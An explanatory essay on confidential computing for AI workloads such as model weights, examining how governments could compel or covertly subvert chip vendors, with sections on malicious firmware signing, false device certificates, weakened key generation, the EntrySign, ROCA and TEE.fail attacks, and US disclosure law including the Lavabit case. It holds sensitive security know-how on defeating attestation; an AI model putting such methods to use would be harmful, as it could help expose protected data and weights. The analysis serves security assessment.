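# Legal compulsion and covert subversion of hardware security vendors

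## Trusted hardware and the power its makers hold

Trusted hardware lets a person run private work on a machine that someone else owns and controls. It is mainly used in cloud computing, where a company rents a server from a provider such as Google or Amazon and does not want the provider's staff, or an intruder in the provider's systems, to read what the server is processing. The chip encrypts the work in memory and produces signed evidence of the software it is running. Before sending anything secret, the customer can remotely check this evidence against keys belonging to the hardware vendor, the company that designs or makes the chip, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

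Trusted hardware greatly reduces how much a customer needs to trust the cloud provider, but the customer still has to place a great deal of trust in the hardware vendor. Vendors are subject to governments, so could a government force or secretly induce a vendor to misuse its keys, and would anyone find out?

AI developers have particular reason to care about the answer. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes using confidential computing (the industry's name for this kind of protection) to safeguard model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a thief would need to run a copy. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and outside evaluators' private test questions went into the same protected machine on Google's cloud, without the evaluators seeing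 the weights or Google seeing the questions.

### Signatures, firmware and roots of trust

Most trusted hardware mechanisms rely on public-key signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that is kept secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits that exact message. This shows which key approved the message, but not whether the message is true. Anyone who obtains a copy of the private key can sign whatever they like, and nobody can distinguish their signatures from the original signer's.

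A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular holder. The key that signed it may need its own certificate, and so on up a chain that ends at a root key, which the customer accepts without further proof.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and runs many of its security functions, underneath the operating system. Vendors replace it after sale to fix flaws. To prevent others from replacing it, the chip loads only firmware that carries an approved signature, a practice called firmware signing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the hardware vendor typically grants this approval, although it may be feasible to transfer that authority to someone else.

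The root of trust is the set of keys and code, fixed in the chip, that every later security check depends on. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor meant to keep data and code secret even from the machine's operator. Attestation is a chip's signed statement of what it is and what code it runs, which a customer checks against the vendor's certificates. "Trusted" has a narrow meaning here. Intel's *Device Attestation Model in Confidential Computing Environment* (2023) uses an industry definition under which something is trusted if it always behaves as expected for its purpose. It adds that a machine with a known flaw that exposes a secret key can be trusted in this sense without being secure.

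### A secret model on a rented server

Suppose a company has trained an AI model and wants to run it on a rented server with an AMD central processor and an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor (GPU) that does most of the arithmetic. The company encrypts the weights, copies the encrypted file to the server and keeps the decryption key on its own system, which should release the key only to a machine in the right condition. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's overview of attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives almost this case as one of its standard uses.

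When the server powers on, a small, separate secure processor inside the AMD chip starts before the main cores and runs AMD's firmware. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), this processor creates a new encryption key for each protected virtual machine, the software-defined computer that the customer rents, and never releases the key in readable form. The hypervisor, the provider's program for running virtual machines, can read everything inside them on an ordinary server, but here it can read only encrypted memory.

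The company cannot inspect much of this itself. It takes AMD's word that the silicon contains no backdoor and that the secure processor's firmware does what AMD's documents describe. Trask and colleagues built the upper layers of their system from public source code, so that anyone could recompile it and compare the result. The lowest layers in the central processor are closed, so they trust the vendor for those.

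The GPU also has a secure boot process. According to NVIDIA's own account, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), it runs only firmware with NVIDIA's signature. Outsiders know little about what that firmware does. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct the design from patents, driver code and intercepted messages, using a server much like the one in this example. They also scanned about four million addresses through which a host computer can reach the H100's control registers. With confidential mode on, 1,042 still returned non-zero values. Some registers must stay open so that the provider can manage the GPU. NVIDIA publishes no general description of what the registers do, so the company has to take NVIDIA's word that none of the open ones exposes anything important.

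Next comes measurement, which relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data, and any change to the data gives a different fingerprint. As AMD's secure processor loads each page of the virtual machine's initial memory, it folds that page into a running value, or digest:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of page contents, page address, page type, permissions)

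SHA-384 is a standard hash function. Each value feeds into the next, so changing one byte or loading the same pages in a different order changes the final digest. The company can compute the correct digest beforehand from its own copy of the software, but it cannot check that AMD's firmware took the measurement properly. The digest also covers only what was in memory at launch, so a match doesn't verify software that loads later or reveal flaws in the software the company chose.

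Intel's equivalent system, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), depends on Intel software called the TDX module. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), a study of a rented Google server by the security firm CENSUS, found no official way for outsiders to rebuild that module and reproduce its measurement, so the firm had to accept the measurement as given.

The company now asks the virtual machine for proof, sending a random number so that nobody can answer with an old report. The virtual machine passes that number and a hash of a newly created public key to the secure processor, which returns an attestation report of about one kilobyte. The report contains the digest, the firmware versions, an identifier for the chip and settings such as whether debugging is off. The secure processor signs it with a key derived from secrets in that individual chip.

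This step works only if nobody else can make the same signature. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) says that current TEEs assume, among other things, that no one, including the manufacturer, knows the root of trust. How much a customer has to trust the manufacturer on this depends on the product. AMD's usual signing key is derived from secrets in the chip that no software is supposed to be able to read, but AMD also offers cloud providers an alternative key whose seeds it keeps. CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, and so could re-sign a tampered report without breaking the certificate chain. The firm called such an event malicious and unlikely.

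The company verifies who signed the report by checking a chain of certificates. AMD's root key signs a second AMD key for each processor family, and that key signs a certificate for the individual chip. The company downloads these certificates from AMD, compares the root with a copy it already holds, checks each signature and consults AMD's list of revoked certificates. AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, a guide for Amazon's cloud customers, shows how to do most of this in three commands. Its sample output begins "The AMD ARK was self-signed!", which means that no outside body vouches for the AMD Root Key (ARK). The company therefore has to trust AMD to issue chip certificates only for real chips with the advertised protections.

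The GPU has to pass a similar check, for which the company relies even more on the vendor. Software inside the virtual machine follows five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, checks with an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked, and reads a signed report with 64 measurement records. The company cannot calculate the correct values for closed firmware, so the software compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes and signs. In Intel's general model of device attestation, the manufacturer likewise both certifies the device and supplies the values that its measurements should match.

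Attestation can confirm that a device is the vendor's own product and runs firmware that the vendor approved. If the vendor had approved something harmful and published matching reference values, the check would still succeed. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a starting server implicitly trusts that its hardware vendors "did the right thing", but they claim too much when they say that attestation confirms this.

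Once everything matches, the company's system sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the attested virtual machine. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs, the encryption extends to the connections between GPUs. Nobody from the company has seen the server, and the system releases the key on the basis of a few kilobytes of signed data. Anyone who can produce data that passes the checks gets the key.

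Most customers are better off with this arrangement, because on a conventional server they would have to trust the provider's whole software stack and everyone with administrative access to it. Asad and colleagues, who work at the company Confidential.ai, describe AMD's design as replacing trust in many parties with "concentrated trust in one". Trask and colleagues go further, arguing that the cloud provider and the chipmaker would have to collude to break the guarantees, so a customer who thinks the two have too little incentive to collude can be very confident that the guarantees will hold. They add that the closed firmware is identical for every user of the hardware, which gives the provider no way to target one victim.

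These arguments concern providers and the commercial incentives of two companies, but a government may have authority over both companies at once. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, nothing in the protocol stops a spy agency and a manufacturer from jointly producing valid attestations. The survey adds that this would not necessarily let the agency read a TEE that is already running, though the agency might be able to add a fake one to a network unnoticed.

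### Five ways for a state to obtain a vendor's power

Governments can gain access to a vendor's keys and skills in several ways, which differ in legal basis and visibility. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Route | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compelled disclosure | Orders the vendor to hand over something it already holds | A court orders a chipmaker to surrender a copy of a signing key |
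| Compelled assistance | Orders the vendor to do something | An agency orders a chipmaker to write and sign altered firmware |
| Public mandate | Requires a feature of all such products through a published law or rule | A statute requires every advanced AI chip to report its location |
| Inducement | Obtains cooperation by money, favour, appeal or pressure, without an order | An official mentions a pending export licence while asking a chipmaker for help |
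| Covert subversion | Secretly weakens the product, with or without the vendor's knowledge and without a public legal order | An intelligence service recruits an engineer, who plants a flaw in a chip design |

The distinction between disclosure and assistance matters for trusted hardware because a state that obtains a signing key can sign firmware itself, as often as it likes, while a state that can only order assistance has to go back to the vendor each time. Other distinctions are less clear. Covert subversion may involve paying a vendor's executives, and an order for disclosure or assistance may be public or may come with a gag order, a legal ban on revealing the order's existence or contents.

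### The worry as an argument

Put as an argument, the worry has five premises.

1. The vendor has the technical power. It could defeat the protection of its own products, for example by signing altered firmware or certifying a machine that is not a genuine chip.
2. A state has legal or covert means to direct that power, by at least one of the five routes.
3. The vendor cannot effectively refuse. It might go to court, protest in public or threaten to leave the market, but none of this would prevent the act.
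4. The act can stay hidden from the customers whose secrets are at stake.
5. The state would find it worth doing when other ways in exist. A state that wants a company's model weights could also bribe an employee, break into the company's network or attack the server directly. Researchers have already extracted the secret behind the signing keys of an earlier generation of AMD processors with software alone, Asad and colleagues report, which is enough to forge attestation reports on the affected chips.

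The conclusion is that trusted hardware cannot be relied on to protect a customer's secrets from a state with a hold over the vendor.

The argument holds only if all five premises are true of the same state, vendor and act. A power to demand stored records satisfies the second premise if the vendor has a copy of the key on file, but not if the state needs someone to write new firmware. How much secrecy the fourth premise requires also depends on the state's aim. A state that wants to monitor a customer for years has to hide its access for that long, while one that wants to copy a set of model weights needs secrecy only until the copy is complete.

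## What a vendor could be made to do

The argument's first premise is that a vendor could defeat the protection of its own products. It could do so in at least five ways, which require different people inside the company and leave different evidence.

| Act | Who must take part | Can it be aimed at one customer? | Does it expose past data? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing malicious firmware or microcode | Engineers who know the code, and whoever controls the signing system | Yes | Mostly not | A signed file, and on some products a changed measurement |
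| Certifying a false device key | Staff who run the certificate service | Yes | Only if the customer then releases a key to older data | A valid certificate for a chip that does not exist |
| Weakening key generation | A designer, or someone at the factory | No, though the state can choose whose keys to break | Yes | Sometimes a pattern in the keys |
| Handing over signing or provisioning keys | The few people who control the keys | Yes, without the vendor knowing whom | Rarely | None that a customer can see |
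| Passing on a known flaw or leaving it unfixed | One informed employee, or the managers who decide on repairs | The flaw affects everyone, but the state can choose its targets | Depends on the flaw | Little beyond an ordinary delay |

### Signing malicious firmware or microcode

A vendor could write firmware that gives the hypervisor the encryption key of a protected virtual machine, and sign it as usual. It could do the same with microcode, the small programs inside a processor that define how some of its instructions work. At least one engineer would have to know the closed code well enough to alter it, and someone with access to the signing system would have to sign the result.

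The signature gets the code past the chip's check, but somebody still has to install it, and on a rented server that is usually the cloud provider. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that AMD's firmware can come from the motherboard's flash memory at startup or from a command to a running server. A customer who checks a machine at the start of a session therefore cannot rule out a later change.

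The vendor could send a special build to one server, or send every server the same build, written to misbehave only on chips with certain identifiers. Running identical firmware everywhere therefore gives no protection against the company that writes it, though Trask and colleagues argued that it prevents the provider from singling out a victim.

Whether a customer could notice depends on the product. On AMD's chips, the key that signs attestation reports depends on the firmware's version number. To derive it, the chip hashes a secret root seed many times, but fewer times for newer versions. Reversing a hash is impractical, so old firmware cannot compute the key for newer firmware. According to Shen and Qin, the firmware's contents do not affect the key, and AMD can issue several releases under one version number. A malicious build with the current number would therefore sign with the same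 key as the genuine one. Since the firmware also writes the report, it could insert whatever digest the customer expects.

Intel's and NVIDIA's reports give the customer slightly more information. Intel's contain a hash of the TDX module, which would normally change if the module were altered. CENSUS lists this hash among the values that a customer should check. NVIDIA would have to publish new reference values for altered GPU firmware, or at least supply them to the target.

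In 2025 Google researchers showed that a flaw called EntrySign let them make microcode that AMD processors accepted as AMD's own. The processors used a function called CMAC as a hash when checking microcode signatures, but anyone who knows CMAC's key can construct different inputs with the same result. According to Google's explanation, reproduced in the mailing-list post *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025), every processor in AMD's Zen family needs the same key to do the check. The researchers found that the key in an old Zen 1 chip was an example from a US government standard, and that AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4.

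Their demonstration made the instruction that programs use to request a random number always return 4, according to heise online's *AMD closes serious microcode vulnerability*. A program that relied on this instruction alone would have created keys an attacker could predict. Exploiting the flaw requires administrator rights on the server, according to Tenable's database entry *CVE-2024-56161*, and a cloud provider has those rights. The entry adds that an attacker could then break both the secrecy and the integrity of a protected AMD virtual machine.

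EntrySign was an engineering mistake, not the act of a state. AMD holds the real signing key, so it could produce the same effects without exploiting a flaw. A state would want something subtler than a random number generator that always returns 4, because the simplest test would catch that.

### Certifying a false device key

A vendor's certificate service is supposed to sign only the public keys of real chips, but it could also sign one whose private key is held by an ordinary program. That program could then write an attestation report with any measurements the customer wants to see, sign it, and present certificates that chain to the vendor's genuine root. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a group that works on the Ethereum blockchain, counts phony certificates among the most obvious holes in current attestation.

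Issuing a false certificate takes fewer people than making malicious firmware, because nobody has to alter a chip or understand its code. The staff who run the certificate service could do it alone. They could give the certificate only to the state, which would show it only to the target. The state would still have to replace the real machine with its false one, so it would need the cloud provider's help or control over the customer's connection.

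In the example of the secret model, the company's system would approve the false report and send the decryption key to the impostor. The company had already copied the encrypted weights to the server, so the impostor could use the key to decrypt them there. Work that the customer had done earlier on real hardware would stay protected, unless the same key opened it.

The customer receives the evidence, a certificate for a chip that does not exist, but the certificate passes every check, so the customer has no reason to examine it further. A customer who keeps a list of the chips it expects to use would notice an unfamiliar identifier, and a public log of certificates might expose one the vendor should not have issued.

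### Weakening key generation

Keys are only as strong as the random numbers used to generate them. Suppose a chip is meant to choose a 128-bit key at random. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. An attacker has to try half of them on average, which would take about 5 × 10²¹ years at a billion guesses a second.

Now suppose somebody has weakened the generator so that only 32 bits of real randomness remain. The keys are still 128 bits long and look no different, but the chip can produce only 2³² of them, or about 4.3 billion. An attacker who knows how to list them needs about 2.1 billion guesses on average, which takes about two seconds at the same speed.

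*Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; first presented in 2013) describes a random number generator with this weakness. The researchers took a design based on the generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors and changed only the doping of some transistors, the impurities that determine how silicon conducts. This fixed the values in parts of the generator's internal memory, so an attacker could choose how many bits stayed random. The generator's last step encrypts with AES, a standard cipher whose output looks random even when its inputs barely differ. With 32 random bits left, the output passed the full test suite of NIST, the US standards institute.

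The generator also has a self-test, which runs at each startup and compares a 32-bit checksum with a stored value. Becker and colleagues note that an attacker can search for fixed values that give the right checksum, so the altered generator passes this test too. Microscope inspection normally compares the wiring with the design, and the alteration leaves the wiring unchanged. This was an academic exercise, and the researchers knew of no reported hardware trojan in practice at the time.

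A tester who suspected the trick could look for repeated outputs. If only 2³² outputs are possible, a sample of about 77,000 has an even chance of containing a repeat, which would almost never happen with truly random 128-bit numbers. If the attacker left 64 random bits, the tester would need about five billion outputs for the same chance. Breaking one key would then take about 107 days on average at a trillion guesses a second, and a state could probably devote that much computing to a valuable target.

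The ROCA flaw of 2017 shows what happens when weak keys reach the market. In *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, Nemec, Sys and colleagues studied RSA keys made by chips from Infineon, one of the three largest makers of secure chips. An RSA key pair depends on two secret primes, and anyone who can recover them from the public key can decrypt the owner's messages and forge the owner's signatures. Infineon's software built its primes from a formula that made them too predictable, most likely to save time. In a 512-bit key, each 256-bit prime had only 99 bits of randomness.

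Nemec and colleagues estimated that breaking one of the widely used 2048-bit keys would take a single processor core under 100 years at worst and half that on average. A thousand cores would need about 18 days on average. Like EntrySign, the flaw was a mistake and not a state act. The researchers estimated that it affected at least tens of millions of devices, including identity cards, passports and tokens for signing software.

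The faulty code dated from 2012 at the latest, so it went unnoticed for at least five years in products certified to demanding security standards. Infineon had given even the certifiers only the compiled software. The researchers had neither that nor the source code, and found the flaw through statistical oddities in a large number of keys. Once they understood it, they could recognise an affected public key in microseconds.

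Anyone who worked out the formula could exploit ROCA, but only someone who knows the fixed values can exploit the trojan described by Becker and colleagues. A state would prefer the trojan because it would not expose its own citizens' keys to rivals. A rigged random number generator can also hide this kind of exclusive access in its mathematics, as critics suspected the Dual_EC_DRBG standard did.

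Neither kind of weakness can be confined to one customer, because every chip from the same design or production run has it. CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, the researchers' announcement of the ROCA vulnerability, lists Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu among the companies that had already issued updates. With either kind of weakness, an update can replace a weak key but cannot protect messages that somebody recorded while the key was in use.

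A designer working alone could weaken a random number generator if nobody reviewed the work closely, and the vendor might not know. AMD and NVIDIA have other companies manufacture their chips, and Becker and colleagues created their trojan so that a factory could add it after the chip's design was finished.

### Handing over signing or provisioning keys

A state that has the vendor's signing keys can use them without going back to the vendor, so the vendor does not learn when the state uses them or against whom. The state could also certify fake chips if it had the certificate service's key. Copying a key requires the cooperation of the few people who control it, but no engineering. But vendors usually keep their most important keys in hardware security modules, which are built to use a key without releasing it, so a vendor may find it easier to let the state use a key than to give it a copy.

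These keys sign data and do not decrypt it, so they cannot be used to read previously recorded traffic. Individual chips hold more varied secrets, and what a vendor could hand over depends on which of them it keeps after manufacture.

Intel burns two root secrets into each processor. One is the root seal key, from which the processor derives keys for data that has to survive a restart. Intel states that it generates this key at random and removes all traces of it from its own systems once it is in the chip, though outsiders cannot check the deletion. If Intel's statement is true, it could not help a state read data sealed on a particular machine merely by looking up its key.

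The other is the root provisioning key, which Intel uses to recognise the processor and supply its certificates. According to CENSUS, Intel keeps a copy in a hardware security module. *Intel encryption technology SGX*, from heise online, reports that older Intel documents described the same arrangement, but Intel no longer provides documentation on this key.

It is unclear how much Intel can do with its copy. Another secret, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), certifies the keys that sign a machine's attestation reports. heise online describes the PCK as derived from both root secrets. If so, Intel could not recompute it after deleting the seal key. But CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive it (see the previous section).

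AMD publishes less, and Shen and Qin found no public documentation of how it protects the root seed in each chip. The way its certificate service works suggests that AMD keeps the seeds, or something equivalent, for its usual signing key as well as for the alternative one. A customer sends the service a chip's identifier and firmware version numbers, and receives a certificate for the matching public key. That public key depends on the secret seed, so AMD must have kept the seed or something computed from it, unless it calculated the public keys in advance. AMD is unlikely to have calculated them all, because three version numbers from 0 to 255 allow about 16.8 million combinations for each chip.

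*Nvidia Hopper H100*, by the confidential-computing company Edgeless Systems, says that each H100 has a unique private key "burned into the fuses" during production and that NVIDIA certifies the matching public key. NVIDIA itself says the root of trust is on the chip. A key burned into fuses could have been created inside the chip, where nobody need ever see it, or created outside and copied in. Flashbots warns that whoever creates a key outside the chip can keep a copy. It also notes that as many as ten parties may have access to a chip during packaging, testing and delivery, and some of them might be able to extract an unprotected key.

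A vendor that has deleted all its device secrets can still create a new key and certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, so a promise to delete them protects a customer less than it may appear to. Retained secrets matter most when a customer accepts only certain known chips, because the state then has to impersonate one of them.

### Passing on a known flaw or leaving it unfixed

Vendors often learn of flaws in their products months before the public does. One member of the security team could quietly pass a report of a flaw to an intelligence service. The people who decide on repairs would have to agree to leave a serious flaw unrepaired for long, but none of them would have to write or sign anything.

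A deliberate delay would be hard to recognise because ordinary delays are long. Google told AMD about EntrySign on 25 September 2024. AMD gave its business customers a confidential fix on 17 December, and the public announcement followed on 3 February 2025, 131 days after the report. A fix had already appeared in January on the website of the computer maker ASUS. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers, complained in a mailing-list discussion that Solar Designer reproduces that AMD had been "really excruciating to deal with" and that he had not been allowed to see the patch until then.

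Such embargoes give customers time to install fixes before attackers learn of a flaw. Meanwhile, the vendor and a few other companies know how to break a product that everyone else still trusts. A state could ask to be told as well.

Vendors also decide openly that some flaws need no repair. Shen and Qin carried out the software-only attack mentioned earlier on AMD's Milan processors. Its second stage extracts the root seed, from which an attacker can compute the signing key for any firmware version, even the newest. They disclosed this stage to AMD on 8 April 2026. Three weeks later AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack requires first exploiting another flaw that AMD had already disclosed.

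That reason is weak, because the first flaw is in code that nobody can change after manufacture, and the signing keys are meant to keep a machine with old, vulnerable firmware from passing as an updated one. Nothing suggests that a government influenced the decision, but AMD could have sent the same reply if one had.

A flaw may also remain useful long after the vendor has repaired it. Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that a complete fix requires new startup firmware from each computer's maker, not just an operating system update. A state could therefore find vulnerable servers more than a year after the public announcement without AMD's help.

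How much past data is at risk depends on the flaw. ROCA exposed old messages, while someone who used EntrySign could tamper with a machine only once the malicious microcode was running. The vendor also cannot reserve an unrepaired flaw for one government, because the flaw exposes every customer to anyone else who discovers it. This gives the vendor a commercial reason to resist and the state some reason to prefer another method.

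### What an attacker can do without the vendor

In October 2025 researchers disclosed a way to get some of the same results without any vendor's help. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that sits between a server's memory and the socket it plugs into, and records the data passing between the memory and the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

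The recorded data is encrypted, but the attack exploits a regularity in the encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposed defense against such attacks, explains that current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address to the same result. An attacker who watches long enough can match repeated patterns to known values and work out a secret piece by piece.

Chuang and colleagues recovered the PCK from an Intel server that Intel's checks classed as fully up to date. CENSUS's claim that only Intel could access the private part of this key was evidently too strong. With the key, the researchers could sign false attestation reports on any processor, as if Intel had certified a false chip for them. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a GPU in another computer as their own, and ran a language model chat program that passed the checks without any hardware protection.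 On AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from software inside a protected virtual machine.

The vendors do not plan to fix this in existing chips. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that its protection is not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel indicated to the researchers that no microcode update could change how its processors encrypt memory. *TEE Anchor* describes it as unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for robust hardware fixes.

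A state could therefore buy a suitable Intel server, extract its key and imitate a genuine machine without Intel's help or knowledge. That makes the fifth premise, that compelling a vendor would be worth the trouble, harder to defend for customers who accept any chip with a valid certificate. Some operators have responded by checking that a chip is in a known data centre, or by accepting only chips on a fixed list. A key from a server bought elsewhere would fail either check. The state would then have to tamper with a server inside that data centre, perhaps by pressuring the cloud provider, or get the vendor to impersonate a listed chip or sign firmware for it.

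## Orders to hand over data and keys

A disclosure order covers only what a company already holds. For a chipmaker, that may include signing keys, copies of the secrets in individual chips, source code and records of who bought which chip, but not altered firmware that nobody has written yet.

Public argument about such orders often centres on the US CLOUD Act of 2018. In 2019 Sophie in 't Veld, a member of the European Parliament, wrote that it gave Americans "direct access to European databases". In November 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, ordered diplomats to counter foreign concerns about the Act, according to The News International's *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns* (2026). The Act's text does not support some people's broader claim that it lets Washington direct any American chip company, although the US government might be able to obtain a chipmaker's keys by other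 legal means.

### The Stored Communications Act and the CLOUD Act

The CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA). The SCA governs how US investigators obtain customers' data from businesses that let users send and receive communications, such as email companies, and from businesses that offer storage or computer processing to the public over a network, such as cloud companies.

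Investigators have to show more to get more revealing data. The U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records* lets them obtain a customer's name, address, connection times and payment details with a subpoena. Other customer records require at least a court order based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. The contents of messages and files generally require a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. The statute still permits orders on less than probable cause for some content, but the Justice Department changed its practice after an appeals court ruled in 2010 that the Constitution requires a warrant for stored email.

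The Stored Communications Act (SCA) did not specify whether it covered data stored abroad. In a drug investigation, Microsoft refused to produce a customer's emails from a server in Ireland. The government argued that the order amounted to a demand for disclosure and so should cover anything the company controlled, according to the opinion in *Microsoft v. U.S.* The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, sided with Microsoft in 2016, but at least five federal courts elsewhere agreed with the government. Congress settled the matter in March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court.

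A provider must now disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether stored inside or outside the United States, under the U.S. Code's *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. Congress did not define control. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control" for Privacy Issues*, expect courts to borrow from older evidence rules that use the same phrase. They distinguish legal control, such as ownership, from day-to-day control, such as routine access, and argue that a sufficient degree of either is enough. An American firm that routinely processes a British client's personnel files would probably control them, though it does not own them. The firm would probably not control a database that it has a contractual right to open but has never opened.

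### Foreign law and foreign governments

A provider that fears breaking another country's law can ask the court to cancel or narrow a demand for content. It must do so within 14 days, the customer must be neither a US person nor a US resident, and the other country must have an agreement with the United States under the CLOUD Act. The court then weighs factors including both governments' interests, the penalties the provider might face and whether investigators could get the data another way. Without such an agreement, the provider can still appeal to comity, the courts' practice of giving weight to other countries' laws.

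CLOUD Act agreements mainly help foreign police. Previously, police usually had to ask the US government for help, and a successful request took ten months on average, according to a figure cited in *United States and United Kingdom Sign the First Bilateral Agreement*. Under an agreement, they can send an order directly to an American company without the US government reviewing each one, as the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act* explains. The order must concern serious crime, identify a specific person, account or device, and not target Americans.

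Under the U.S. Code, a CLOUD Act agreement may not create "any obligation that providers be capable of decrypting data". This gives providers limited protection, because the same clause also forbids any limitation that prevents them from decrypting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) calls the agreements "encryption neutral" and says that governments remain free to order decryption where their own laws allow it.

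### Does the CLOUD Act cover chipmakers?

The Stored Communications Act (SCA) covers two categories of company: those that carry people's messages and those that rent out computing. Designing and selling chips does not put a company in either category. Even a covered provider has to disclose only communications and information about customers, which do not include a firmware signing key. The Act also contains no power to make a company build or sign something.

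Some chipmakers run online services that customers use to download certificates or check whether a certificate is still valid. A court might treat such a service as remote computing. Investigators could then demand logs showing who had checked which chip and when, but this would not obviously entitle them to the key that signs the certificates.

The CLOUD Act applies to any covered provider under US jurisdiction, which can include a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. Other countries have similar powers, so the emphasis on American companies is also misleading. Belgian courts have demanded data from Yahoo! and Skype on the ground that they offered services in Belgium. More than 60 countries belong to the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which requires each member to have the power to order a person in its territory to hand over computer data that the person possesses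 or controls. This power is not limited to communications companies, and a signing key is computer data, so the Convention fits a chipmaker better than the CLOUD Act does.

Hemmings and colleagues conclude that the Act mainly confirmed what most courts had already held. The Justice Department goes further and says the Act gave it no new authority. That is too strong for the Second Circuit, where investigators could not use SCA warrants for data abroad between the 2016 ruling and the Act.

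### Customer data and signing keys

The CLOUD Act matters more for cloud operators. In the earlier example of the secret model, investigators with a warrant could make the cloud operator hand over the stored file, billing details and logs. The operator has only an encrypted copy of the weights, so investigators could not read them. The SCA's disclosure rules do not require a provider to be able to decrypt what it stores.

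Investigators could order the model's owner to hand over the weights or the decryption key, but the owner would then know about the investigation. They could instead seek the chipmaker's signing key and use it to impersonate a genuine machine, but that would require a legal tool other than the CLOUD Act.

An ordinary search warrant lets officers enter a place in the United States and take the particular things a judge has approved. A chipmaker's key is not evidence of a customer's crime in the usual sense, so the government would have to argue that it needed the key to read the evidence. If the key were in a hardware security module, officers could take the module but might be unable to extract the key or operate the module without the company's staff.

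A grand jury subpoena is probably a better fit. A grand jury, a group of 16 to 23 people who examine evidence and decide whether to charge someone with a crime, can order a company to produce data it controls, even abroad. In the 1980s courts enforced subpoenas against the Miami branch of the Bank of Nova Scotia for records held in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The chipmaker could ask a court to cancel the subpoena as too burdensome, and would have a good argument if the key protected millions of customers who were not under investigation.

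### The Lavabit case

*In Re: Under Seal* (Agee, 2014), an appeals court opinion, describes how the US government obtained the private keys of Lavabit in 2013. Lavabit was a small email service with about 400,000 users, owned by Ladar Levison. It protected mail in transit with TLS, the standard encryption between a user's computer and a server, which the court calls by its older name, SSL. Lavabit had five private keys, one for each mail protocol it supported, and used them for all its users. Anyone with those keys could read users' traffic and impersonate Lavabit's server, and might be able to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

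Investigators wanted information about one Lavabit user. The court sealed his name, but a later Lavabit filing identified him as Edward Snowden, who had recently leaked documents about US surveillance, according to emptywheel's *DOJ to Apple* (2016). On 28 June 2013 a judge allowed the FBI to attach a device to Lavabit's system to record the user's metadata, such as whom he wrote to and when, but not what he wrote. The order also required Lavabit to give the technical help needed to install and use the device. Levison refused, and for the next eleven days he ignored the FBI's requests to discuss the order.

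On 13 July Levison offered to collect the metadata himself for $2,000. He would deliver it after 60 days, or from time to time as his schedule allowed, and daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government declined because it wanted the data in real time and had no way to check what he sent. On 16 July it obtained a warrant under the SCA for everything needed to decrypt the user's communications, including the private keys. It also sought the keys through a grand jury subpoena, which it later withdrew. Levison let the FBI install its device, but the device was useless without the keys because it could not separate the target's encrypted traffic from that of other users.

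Lavabit asked the trial court to cancel the warrant, arguing that it was unconstitutionally broad and would unduly burden the business. The judge refused on 1 August. He accepted that the government would not collect other users' data, although the keys would make this possible, and gave Levison until the next afternoon to hand them over. Levison supplied the keys as an 11-page printout in 4-point type that was largely illegible. On 5 August the court imposed a fine of $5,000 a day for contempt, and two days later he supplied the keys in usable form, 22 days after the warrant.

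He also closed Lavabit. The ACLU of Virginia's *Challenge to Court Order for Encryption Key* says he believed Lavabit could not present itself as secure after giving up its keys. The government had lost six weeks of data about its target.

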